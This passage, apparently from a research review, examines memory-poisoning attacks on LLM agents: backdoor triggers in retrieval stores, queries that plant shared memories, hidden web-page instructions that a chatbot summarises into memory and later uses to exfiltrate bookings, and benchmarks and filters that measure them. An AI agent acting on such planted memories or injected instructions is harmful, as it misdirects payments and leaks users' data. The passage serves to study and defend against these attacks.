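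Poisoned memories can do the most damage when they are reusable procedures, because the agent follows a procedure step by step but only takes a stored fact into account. Some agents revise their procedures after using them. Dash and colleagues argue that such an agent may treat every run without an error as proof that the whole procedure works, including any step an attacker added. For example, if a payment to the wrong account goes through, the agent has no error to learn from.

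This classification helps developers because each channel needs a check in a different place, though real systems don't always fit it neatly. All five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested write at the end of a session, which is a compaction trigger, but some of them extract separate facts instead of writing a summary.

### How much access the attacker needs

A threat model lists what an attacker can see and do. Attacks on agent memory fall into three groups by the access they assume, and a result from one group may be weak evidence about the others.

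Direct access to the store is the strongest assumption. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, studied agents that keep past requests with their solutions and look up the most similar ones when a new request arrives. An embedder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, makes this comparison possible. For a new request q and a stored request k, the similarity is

sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (|E(q)| × |E(k)|)

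where E is the embedder. The attacker adds a few records with harmful solutions to the store. The attacker also chooses a short trigger phrase, tuned so that any request containing it is much more similar to the planted records than to the rest. Requests without the phrase work as usual, which makes the attack hard to notice. Researchers call this a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, but requests containing the trigger retrieved them 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Normal performance fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which seems to describe retrieval alone.

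The attacker in this study can write to the store, inspect the embedder and rely on the trigger appearing in a later request. Inspecting the embedder mattered less, because triggers tuned on one embedder also worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI. Getting the trigger into a request is a bigger obstacle, because a finance manager has no reason to type an unfamiliar phrase.

In the second group, the attacker only needs to be a user. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack in which someone sends the agent ordinary queries, and the agent saves its answers as records that it later retrieves when serving someone else. If the invoice agent keeps one memory for the whole company, a dishonest clerk could plant records that mislead the agent when the manager asks for a payment. The attack depends on users sharing a memory,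 so it does not threaten a personal assistant that stores only its owner's conversations. The paper's recommended remedies include giving each user a separate memory.

In the third group, the attacker controls only content that the agent meets during a task. Piet and colleagues assume someone who can send the user an email but cannot touch the memory, the system prompt or the user's requests. Pulipaka and colleagues assume someone who controls a document, web page or code repository and takes no part in any later conversation. In one of their examples, a marketing page leads the assistant to falsely remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. In another, the assistant falsely remembers that the user wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

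Piet and colleagues object that earlier work on memory poisoning assumed either direct access to the memory store or a malicious user, neither of which is realistic when an agent serves a trusted user but reads untrusted content. The objection is sound for the invoice agent, because someone who can edit its memory directly has already broken into the company's systems and may have easier ways to steal money.

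The 2026 studies answer the objection that memory poisoning needs privileged access by removing that access and showing that attacks still work. Piet and colleagues report success rates of up to 85% and 100% against models from OpenAI and Google. Their attacker still knows a great deal, including the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory system. They defend this as a worst case, and point out that an attacker could learn much of it by probing a similar agent they had set up themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows any of this, and neither do Dash and colleagues. The objection is therefore no longer convincing, although most of the evidence comes from simulated mailboxes and documents.

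The older results still matter where outsiders can change what an agent retrieves. Chen and colleagues cite a store hosted by another company and a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

### Attempts and demonstrations outside the benchmarks

The best public evidence that people try to poison assistants' memories comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that, over 60 days, its security researchers had found 50 different memory-poisoning prompts in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with an AI assistant. Clicking one opened the assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

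All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools whose makers advertise them as a way to promote websites. It calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning and compares it to the tricks websites use to rise in search results.

These are attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The article's stories of a ruined business and a misled parent are hypothetical. The count does show that ordinary companies, without any special access or technical skill, considered the method worth trying.

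The links also fall outside the threat models of the 2026 studies. Piet et al., Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. all assume that the attacker cannot alter the user's message, but these links fill in that message with the attacker's instruction. An assistant that distrusts web pages and emails might therefore still obey it. Research that considers only outside content, for the sake of realism, misses the method that companies were using.

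Unit 42, by contrast, published a working attack without a real victim. In its October 2025 demonstration, the researchers played both attacker and victim, using a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The victim asked the chatbot to read a web page that contained hidden instructions, and the chatbot answered normally. When the session ended, the platform included the instructions in the summary it wrote to memory. Days later, the victim booked a trip in a new session. The chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

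The case illustrates the compaction channel, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would work, since Unit 42 reports no success rate. The researchers had left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon told them that switching it on makes the problem easy to mitigate. Unit 42 agrees that the platform's built-in protections can stop this attack, and says the underlying weakness is in language models generally, not in Amazon's product. Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft both sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, though both openly state the limits of their accounts.

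### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose an outsider edits the company's online supplier handbook, which the agent searches before each payment. Chen and colleagues treat this like an attack on memory, because the agent retrieves both kinds of text by similarity. Under the definition used here, the handbook is part of the environment, because it does not record the agent's past sessions. As long as the agent has written nothing about the false page to memory, whoever maintains the handbook can fix the problem by correcting the page. If the agent stores a note about the page, the case becomes memory poisoning, and correcting the handbook no longer solves the problem.

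A hostile email can also do harm in session after session without entering the agent's memory. If the agent reads the whole inbox every morning, it rereads the same instruction each time, which is repeated prompt injection from environment state. A tester can distinguish this from memory poisoning by resetting the memory and the environment separately. If the harm continues after the tester clears the memory but leaves the mailbox alone, it does not require memory. If it continues after the tester restores a clean environment but keeps the memory, the memory is causing it.

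Experimenters can attribute an agent's behavior in a later session to memory only if they rule out the agent rereading the hostile text. Pulipaka and colleagues removed the hostile document before the later session began. Yang and colleagues added the hostile text to a single tool result, so the agent could not find it again by repeating the call. However, their environment's state carries over between sessions, so an agent that copied the text into a calendar entry or a file could in principle read it again there, and their measure would count the result as an effect of memory.

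Gradual steering is harder to classify. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five attacks that unfold over many steps, including memory poisoning. In another, a malicious user wears down the agent's safeguards over a long conversation. In a third, product descriptions on a shopping site slowly shift the agent away from the low prices that the user asked for. If these attacks happen within one session and store nothing, they aren't memory poisoning, however long they take. If a user's false statements do enter the memory, whether they count as memory poisoning depends on who reads them later. People may tell their own assistants whatever they like, but the same statements in a shared memory can mislead a colleague, which is the situation that MINJA exploits.

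The last case is a false statement that contains no instruction, which Dash and colleagues call a weak-signal attack. Their example is a document that describes entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure for staying connected to the office network. This falls outside a definition of prompt injection that requires hidden instructions, but it is still memory poisoning if an attacker planted the statement and the agent stores it and later relies on it.

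The note about Halden's bank account may belong to the same category, since honest suppliers also send plain statements that they have changed banks. A false memory can arise without an attacker too, as when an agent that Ye and colleagues studied stored an unreliable distance formula as a lesson. The company can't tell from the wording which of these has happened, so it has to call Halden on a phone number it had before the email arrived.

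## Measuring a poisoned memory across sessions

A tester who plants a false statement can trace it from the start, whereas a company that finds a strange note in its agent's memory may never learn where it came from. The tester can measure how often the agent writes the statement to memory, retrieves it and acts on it. Each of these stages has its own success rate, and published studies sometimes use the same name for different rates.

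### Three stages and their denominators

Suppose a tester runs 100 copies of the invoice agent, and each copy reads a false email about Halden's bank account on Monday. Sixty copies store the false account. On Friday the manager asks every copy to pay Halden. The memory system retrieves the note in 30 of them, and 12 of those pay the wrong account. The three rates are:

- write rate: 60 of 100 runs, or 60%
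- retrieval rate: 30 of the 60 runs that stored the note, or 50%
- action rate: 12 of the 30 runs that retrieved it, or 40%

The overall rate is 12 of 100, which is also the product of the three:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

The stage rates can be multiplied because each one is calculated only over the runs that passed the stage before. The same experiment could be reported as 60% or 12%, depending on which rate is used.

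When a run includes many later sessions, evaluators can measure the attack's success per run or per session. If each of 100 copies of the agent makes ten payments after Monday, one per session, and 12 copies make one wrong payment each, the attack succeeds in 12% of runs but only 1.2% of later sessions. The per-run rate suits a company that fears a single large loss, and the per-session rate suits one that wants to know how often the attack affects its everyday work.

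The term "attack success rate" means different things in different papers. MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, uses it for the share of cases in which the agent stores the false content, whatever happens afterwards. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, uses it for the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal in the session where it first reads the hostile text. The term "retrieval success rate" is just as ambiguous.

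| Benchmark | Published name | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench | Attack success rate | The agent stored the false content | All cases |
| MPBench | Retrieval success rate | The agent's later behaviour reflects that content | Cases with a successful write |
| MemoryDojo | Insertion success rate | The memory system stored the false content, at least in part | All runs |
| MemoryDojo | Attack success rate | The agent carried out the attacker's goal in the session of exposure | All runs |
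| MemoryDojo | Retrieval success rate | The memory system returned the false content | All later sessions |

### Write and behaviour rates in MPBench

MPBench has 3,240 cases covering seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. Each case goes as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task, during which the agent reads hostile content from an outside source.
2. After the session, a model compares the entries in memory with the instruction that the attacker wanted stored. A paraphrase counts as a match.
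3. In a new session, the user makes a related request.
4. A model decides whether the agent's answer or actions reflect the stored instruction.

The cases fall into six classes of attack, which use the write channels described earlier:

- Explicit commands tell the agent to remember something.
- Conditional commands take effect only when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to go ahead.
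- Repeated claims appear several times, so that a summary treats them as important.
- Plausible facts look like the kind of thing the agent's policy tells it to save.
- False precedents imitate the agent's own records of successful jobs.
- Poisoned procedures add a harmful step to a job that the agent then saves for reuse.

Dash and colleagues tested two assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives their two published rates and the product of these rates, which is the share of all cases in which the attack changed later behaviour.

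| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Followed, if written | Overall | Hermes: written | Followed, if written | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
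| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, conditional and explicit commands have nearly equal overall rates, even though the write rate is almost four times as high for conditional commands. This is because OpenClaw rarely followed a conditional command that it had stored. It also stored repeated claims more than twice as often as explicit commands, but the claims changed its behaviour less often. The write rate alone would therefore overstate the danger of conditional commands and repeated claims relative to explicit commands.

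Dash and colleagues summarise the whole benchmark with an attack success rate of 50.46% and a retrieval success rate of 41.05%, averaged over both agents. The overall rates average about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, so the 50.46% figure does not mean that half the attacks worked.

### Why Hermes is more exposed

Dash and colleagues point to two features of Hermes, the first being that it writes to memory more freely. Its standing policy on what to save is more permissive than OpenClaw's, and it condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile content can easily reach. This would explain why plausible facts, which contain no command, got into Hermes's memory in 64.5% of cases and into OpenClaw's in 8.33%.

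Second, Hermes copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to call a search tool. A poisoned note is therefore always in the model's context in Hermes but may go unread in OpenClaw.

This difference also complicates the comparison, because MPBench's second rate combines retrieval with action. For Hermes, it mostly measures whether the model acts on a note already in its context. For OpenClaw, a low rate could mean that the model retrieved the note but didn't act on it, or that it never searched its memory. The second explanation is much less reassuring, because an agent that didn't search on Friday may search next week. A log of memory searches would distinguish the two explanations.

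Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to read and write memory more freely are proportionally easier to poison. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two agents that differ in many ways can't establish a proportion. A better test would use one agent and change only its retention policy or only how it loads memory.

### Simulated delivery and model-based grading

In its email, Slack and web-browsing cases, MPBench supplies the hostile content next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it. The content is in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. This could push the rates in either direction, because the model gets a warning that a real inbox would not include, but is also certain to read the text. In some other cases, the agent has to open a file with a tool. Dash and colleagues say that the choice between the two methods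 does not affect the agent's behaviour, though they also list the simulated delivery as a limitation.

A model grades both stages. Dash and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and report that the model agreed with people. The first judgement is fairly narrow, since the model compares one memory entry with one target instruction. The second is broader. The agent's behaviour may "reflect" an instruction through a tool call, an action or just something it writes, although mentioning a false procedure does less harm than following it.

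Both agents also used the same model, so the results can't show how much of either agent's resistance comes from its design. A model with different safety training might refuse most of the explicit commands.

### Chains of sessions in MemoryDojo

MPBench looks at one later session, but a real assistant goes on working and updating its memory. MemoryDojo, which chains AgentDojo tasks together as described earlier, follows a false statement through many later sessions. Yang and colleagues made 155 of these chains, which they call trajectories, from 97 tasks:

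- 93 trajectories stay within one environment and have 3 to 35 sessions.
- 31 mix all four environments and have 5 to 60 sessions.
- 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

Changes to the records carry over from one session to the next, so an early task could make a later one impossible. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues ran every ordered pair of tasks within an environment, kept only pairs in which both tasks could succeed, and then replayed each complete sequence.

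In the main tests, the hostile text appears only once, at the end of a tool result in the first session. The attacker's goal depends on the environment. For example, it is a $10 transfer to a particular account in the bank environment and a recommendation of a particular hotel in the travel environment. After each session, the memory system receives the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. It does not receive the memories retrieved for that session, so old entries can't spread just because the system copies them again.

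The benchmark compares five memory systems. A-MEM keeps a note for each session and links related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has a core memory that is always in the model's context, along with archives the model can search. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links such facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from.

A model judges whether each store contains the hostile text word for word, reworded, or only in part. All three count as storage, so the reported rates are generous. Yang and colleagues then calculate two measures of later behaviour. Later-task reach is the share of all later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Run-level reach is the share of runs in which it does so at least once.

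The table gives the results for trajectories within one environment, using GPT-5.6-Luna and hostile text that nobody had tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Goal carried out, if retrieved | Later-task reach | Run-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
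| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |

Later-task reach should equal the retrieval rate multiplied by the reach given retrieval, provided that agents carry out the attacker's goal only when the memory system has returned the hostile content. For A-MEM,

0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.210

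which matches the published 21.02%. The other four rows match as well. If agents had often carried out the goal without a poisoned memory in front of them, the products would be too small. The match is therefore modest evidence that memory caused the behaviour, unless Yang and colleagues obtained the conditional rate by dividing the other two, in which case it is only arithmetic.

### Where each system loses the poison

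That product leaves out the storage rate because MemoryDojo's retrieval rate already reflects failures to store the hostile text. The retrieval rate covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the system never stored the text, so multiplying by the storage rate would count those failures twice.

Dividing the retrieval rate by the storage rate roughly estimates how often each system retrieves what it has stored, ignoring differences in run length. The result is about 93% for Mem0 and about 34% for Graphiti. Their later-task reach is almost the same, but for different reasons. Mem0 often fails to store the text, perhaps because a model extracts facts from the session and leaves it out. Graphiti nearly always stores the text but usually doesn't return it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had kept the hostile text word for word in its record of the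 session, but a search returned only short facts about relations, not the text.

A-MEM and Memora return more of the original session, which helps both ordinary work and the attacker. Memora can also return hostile text that did not match the search. In one example, the search returned 12 harmless facts, but one of them linked to the poisoned session record, so Memora added that record to the context.

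Letta has a higher later-task reach than Graphiti but a lower run-level reach. The attack succeeded in fewer of Letta's runs, but when it succeeded, it affected more sessions. This is consistent with Letta having a core memory that the model always sees. A company choosing between the two would have to weigh how often the attack succeeds against how long its effects persist. Run-level reach also depends on the number of sessions in a run, since the agent has 34 later chances to do harm in a 35-session run but only two in a three-session run.

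The five agents carried out the attacker's goal in 21% to 25% of runs during the first session, when they were exposed to the attack. These rates are close because memory was still empty, so the agents were all doing nearly the same thing. For A-MEM and Memora, the attack succeeded in many more runs in later sessions than in the first.

MemoryDojo also records how the hostile content returns. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry stored during the session of exposure, and in propagation, it retrieves one written or rewritten in a later session. Of the sessions in which A-MEM retrieved hostile content, 60.3% involved only original entries, 8.0% only later ones, and 31.7% both. Across the five systems, between 18% and 40% of these sessions included a later entry. Deleting everything the agent stored on the day of the attack would not have removed those later entries.

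### What earlier conversations change

In most attacks in these tests, the agent's memory starts empty, unlike that of an assistant someone has used for months. For the third group of trajectories, Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with about 50 recorded conversations (roughly 500 messages) from a public set of chats. They used the same 31 task sequences as in the second group and ran each one once with each of four attacker goals, so every percentage below is out of 124 runs.

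| Memory system | Retrieved, without history | With history | Later-task reach, without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |

The paper doesn't say whether these runs used tuned attacks, so it is safer to compare them with each other than with the results in the previous table.

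The history hardly affected whether the systems stored the hostile text. Four still stored it in at least 95% of runs, and Mem0 stored it in just under half, as it did without the history. For A-MEM and Memora, the chance of acting on a retrieved memory also stayed the same, at about 12%. The main change was in retrieval, where hundreds of other entries could now be retrieved instead of the hostile one.

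Letta changed the most, from the highest later-task reach without the history to none with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the older memories influenced what Letta moved into its core memory and how it summarised new material, so the hostile text was rarely stored there permanently. With zero successes in 124 runs, a true rate of up to about 2.4% would still be plausible if the runs were independent. The runs share 31 task sequences, so they are not fully independent.

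The other systems are not safe with the history either. The attack still succeeded at least once in 45.16% of Memora's runs, compared with 60.48% without the history. The conversations were general chat, such as requests for documentary recommendations, whereas an invoice agent's memory would be full of notes about suppliers and payments. Those notes might compete more strongly with a false bank account, or they might lead the agent to search for it more often.

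The memory's relevance to the current task mattered even without the history. With A-MEM, agents carried out the attacker's goal in 22.34% of later sessions in the goal's own environment and 3.54% of those in other environments. Retrieval fell only from 82% to 66%, so most of the difference came from agents ignoring a retrieved memory that did not suit the task. Later-task reach also declined over a long series of sessions for every system except Letta, which stayed at about 15% even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the exposure.

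### Sleeper memories stage by stage

Pulipaka and colleagues studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which false memories stay unused until a relevant request arrives. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals. Of these, 500 were to influence what the assistant says, such as making it favour a brand, and 200 were to make it take an action, such as sending data elsewhere.

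The write rate depended on whether the assistant or a separate model saved the memories. When the assistant saved them with its own tool, an automatically tuned attack succeeded in 99.8% of the first group of cases with GPT-5.5 and in 64.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For goals that required action, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The rates were almost always lower when a separate model, the memory manager, wrote the memories. It received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the false statement had to appear in the answer before it could be stored. Given the same conversations, one manager stored the attacker's content in 24.3% of cases and another in 63.8%.

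For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories directly into the store instead of relying on successful attacks. This gave every model the same number of test cases. Otherwise, if a model rarely wrote false memories, there would be too few cases to show how it behaves with one in its store. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory and half were unrelated.

When a model selected the relevant memories, it retrieved the false one for at least 90% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it retrieved the false memory 3–8% of the time if the memory concerned what the assistant says, and 13–18% if it concerned actions. Similarity search, which always returned the five closest matches from a store of 40 to 60 memories, was much less selective. It retrieved the false memory about actions for at least 98% of unrelated requests.

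Once the false memory was in context, the agent performed or attempted the attacker's action on between 60% and 89% of related requests. Later sessions retrieved the false memories at a higher rate, 94–98%. The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as the retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the action rate.

Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated overall rates by following the same cases through all three stages. The table covers related requests and goals that required action, with 100 cases per model.

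| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has by far the lowest overall rate because it refused or ignored nearly every attempt to write to memory. Its two rates of 100% come from only three stored memories, and in the larger test with planted memories it acted on 60% of them. Its protection therefore comes mostly from not storing false memories, and would help much less if one got in some other way. For unrelated requests, no model's overall rate was above 5%.

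The write rates in this table can't come from the same runs as the headline rates. For goals that required action, GPT-5.4's headline write rate was 97% over all 200 cases, but in the overall calculation it was 81% for the related half and 79% for the other half. The overall figures are internally consistent, so they are the better guide to the combined risk.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the counts show that the method works on real products but don't measure how often it would work in general.

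Existing memories made little difference to the write rate here either. With GPT-5.4's own memory tool, the rate for goals about what the assistant says was 38.8% without existing memories and 39.7% with them, averaged over several attacks and defences. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate memory manager, where the rate rose from 19% to 39%. Pulipaka and colleagues could not identify the cause.

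### Records that become harmful together

Each attack so far has involved one false statement that a tester can look for in the store, but an attacker can also divide the content among several records. One note might say that Halden has two bank accounts, another might say that invoices above a certain amount go to the second account, and a third might give that account's number. Each note could be true of an honest supplier, and the agent pays the wrong account only if it retrieves all three.

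*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes such attacks among 1,227 test cases at three levels. At the first level, a single record is openly harmful. At the second, several individually plausible records become harmful when the agent combines them. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular kind of task arises. Checking records one at a time before storage can catch the first kind, but it reveals little about the second because each record looks plausible alone.

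Every case runs once with a clean memory and once with a poisoned one. With a clean memory, the ten models gave the right answer in 91% to 97% of cases. With a poisoned memory and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases across all three levels. GPT-5 had the highest rate of both right answers and attacker's answers, so its competence on the ordinary task did not protect it.

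To find out which records cause a bad answer, Gao and colleagues remove them and run the request again. Let r be the answer with all the retrieved records, r₋ᵢ the answer without record i, and d a measure of how much two answers differ. The influence of one record is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

and the interaction between two is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the answer without both. Suppose d is 1 if removal changes the answer from the attacker's account to Halden's, and 0 if it does not. If the agent needs both notes to go wrong, removing either one corrects the payment, and so does removing both. The interaction is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the notes matters, it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

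Copies can hide a record's effect. If two notes each contain the complete false account, removing only one changes nothing, and the same formula gives an interaction of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A tester who removed one record at a time would conclude that neither note mattered. MemoryDojo often found original and later entries together, so a causal test has to remove groups of related records as well as single ones.

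For the third level, Gao and colleagues compare a record's influence on ordinary requests with its influence on requests that activate it. Answers in all of these tests can also change by chance between runs, so a tester should repeat both versions before attributing a change to a record.

### State checks, judges and a clean memory

Fixed code can grade much of this. It can compare copies of the memory store from before and after the first session to find new entries, search the stored and retrieved text for an exact match to the false statement, and check the final state to see whether the attacker's transfer happened. Testers can make the text search more reliable by including a distinctive detail in the false statement, such as an invented account number, which is more likely to survive rewording than the sentence around it.

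Evaluators need a judge, rather than code, to determine whether a reworded note still has the same meaning or whether a recommendation shows the influence of a false preference. The result depends on the judge's threshold. Pulipaka and colleagues rated the influence of false memories on conversations from 1, for none, to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the memory in 35.5% of conversations if any influence counts, and in 22.5% if only ratings of 3 and 4 count.

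A judge's mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the agent follows a false memory in 1% of sessions, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The measured rate is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.039

or nearly four times the true one. With a true rate of 40%, the same judge would report about 38%. The low rates for OpenClaw in MPBench therefore deserve more caution than the high ones for Hermes.

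Running the same sessions with a clean memory helps correct for the judge's mistaken flags. In the example, the judge would flag 3% of the clean sessions, and subtracting that leaves 0.9%, which is close to the truth. The control also accounts for behaviour that would have happened without the poisoning. A travel agent might recommend the attacker's hotel because it suits the customer, though it would have no innocent reason to send $10 to the attacker's account. MPBench includes 2,997 harmless examples, but Dash and colleagues use them to count filters' false alarms rather than as this kind of control.

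A good control removes only the hostile text. An agent with an empty memory is a poor control because it also lacks useful notes and may fail for that reason. The tester should rerun the first session with the same email minus the false statement, let the memory system write as usual, and then give both agents the same later requests. Both agents should start those requests from the same environment state, so that only their memories differ.

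## Testing defences and the attacker's budget

A false note about Halden's bank account does harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it and changes a payment because of it, so a company can try to stop the attack at any of these steps. Every defence also interferes with some honest memories, because real suppliers change banks too. A useful test therefore measures both how many attacks a defence stops and how much useful work it prevents, and its results include how hard the attacker tried.

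### Where a defence can act

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. The table uses slightly finer categories.

| Defence | Stage it interrupts | Invoice example | Useful memory it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Write, by removing hostile text before the agent reads it | Quarantine the stranger's email | Facts in genuine emails that the filter blocks by mistake |
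| Rule on writing | Write | Store nothing after reading the mailbox | True facts that arrive by email, such as Halden's new phone number |
| Record of origin | None by itself, but other checks can use it | Label the note "from an outside email" | True notes from outsiders, if the system ranks them last |
| Limit at retrieval | Retrieval | Return only short notes, or only trusted ones | Notes that the task needs but the limit excludes |
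| Limit on actions | Action | Ask the manager before paying an account learned from an email | None from the store, but the agent can't act on some of it alone |

Records of origin offer limited protection, because a cryptographic signature on an entry proves which component wrote it, not that the entry is true (*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, 2026). In the invoice case, the company's own memory system writes the false note, so the note's signature would be valid.

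A record of origin helps more when it limits what the agent may do with an entry. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reproduced four published attacks on eight models. Tracking each entry's history did not protect against Trojan Hippo, which succeeded 78.5% of the time with or without it. The paper's own defence refuses to send data to an address that came from an untrusted source, unless the system has since given that address more trust. The defence stopped all 1,152 attacks, 38.2% of which succeeded without it, and the agent completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks either way. These attacks were not designed to beat this defence, so the result is weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

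A memory system can also use an entry's origin when ranking it. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), lowering the priority of entries with a doubtful origin kept attack success at zero with two to fifteen poisoned entries, compared with about 80% without this rule. Forged origins weakened the protection. Ranking by origin also means that a true but untrusted note may never be retrieved. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a ranking in which an untrusted memory could not outrank even a moderately similar trusted one. If Halden changed banks and announced it by email, such a system might keep returning the old account.

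### Four filters on MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested whether filters designed for prompt injection also catch memory poisoning. They split the attacks by whether the text contained explicit markers, such as a command to remember something or heavy repetition. Attacks without markers include plausible facts and false records of past jobs.

| Filter | All attacks caught | With markers | Without markers | False alarms |
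|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

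PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, did best. It caught 84.44% of attacks with markers but only 42.50% of those without, so its overall rate depends on the mix of attacks. The overall rate of 67.66% implies that about 60% of the test attacks had markers (0.6 × 84.44 + 0.4 × 42.50 ≈ 67.66). An attacker who avoided markers would get past PromptArmor more often than not. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than hostile text.

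Dash and colleagues' conclusion that retraining brought no meaningful improvement holds for PromptArmor, which got slightly worse, but is too harsh on CommandSans and PIGuard. CommandSans caught more attacks, and its false alarm rate fell from 45% to under 9%. PIGuard became much better at catching attacks without markers, though it raised sixteen times as many false alarms. Still, no version of any filter caught even half of the attacks without markers.

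Filters may find little to detect in text that contains only false statements. The filter in *Utility Under Attack* caught 83.2% of prompt injections but could not detect an attack of this kind. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and reduced accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of recall from long chat histories, from 85% to 30%.

### When most inputs are harmless

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but almost all of a company's email is harmless. Suppose one input in 1,000 is poisoned. Out of 100,000 inputs, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag 999 of the rest. The share of its alarms that are real is

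(0.001 × 0.6767) / (0.001 × 0.6767 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.063

or about 6%. An employee would have to check about 16 alarms to find each real attack, and 32 attacks would still get through. If the filter deleted everything it flagged, the agent would lose about 15 genuine messages for every hostile one. PIGuard, before retraining, catches far fewer attacks, but about 10% of its alarms would be real.

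The 6% is uncertain. All the published false-alarm rates are multiples of one in 300, which suggests that the test used 300 harmless examples. If so, PromptArmor's 1% is three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%. The share of alarms that are real would be 17% at the lowest rate and 2% at the highest.

### Six defences on nine open models

*Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) followed an attack through four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. The search returned a fake memo that required outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. The next two sessions were harmless. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

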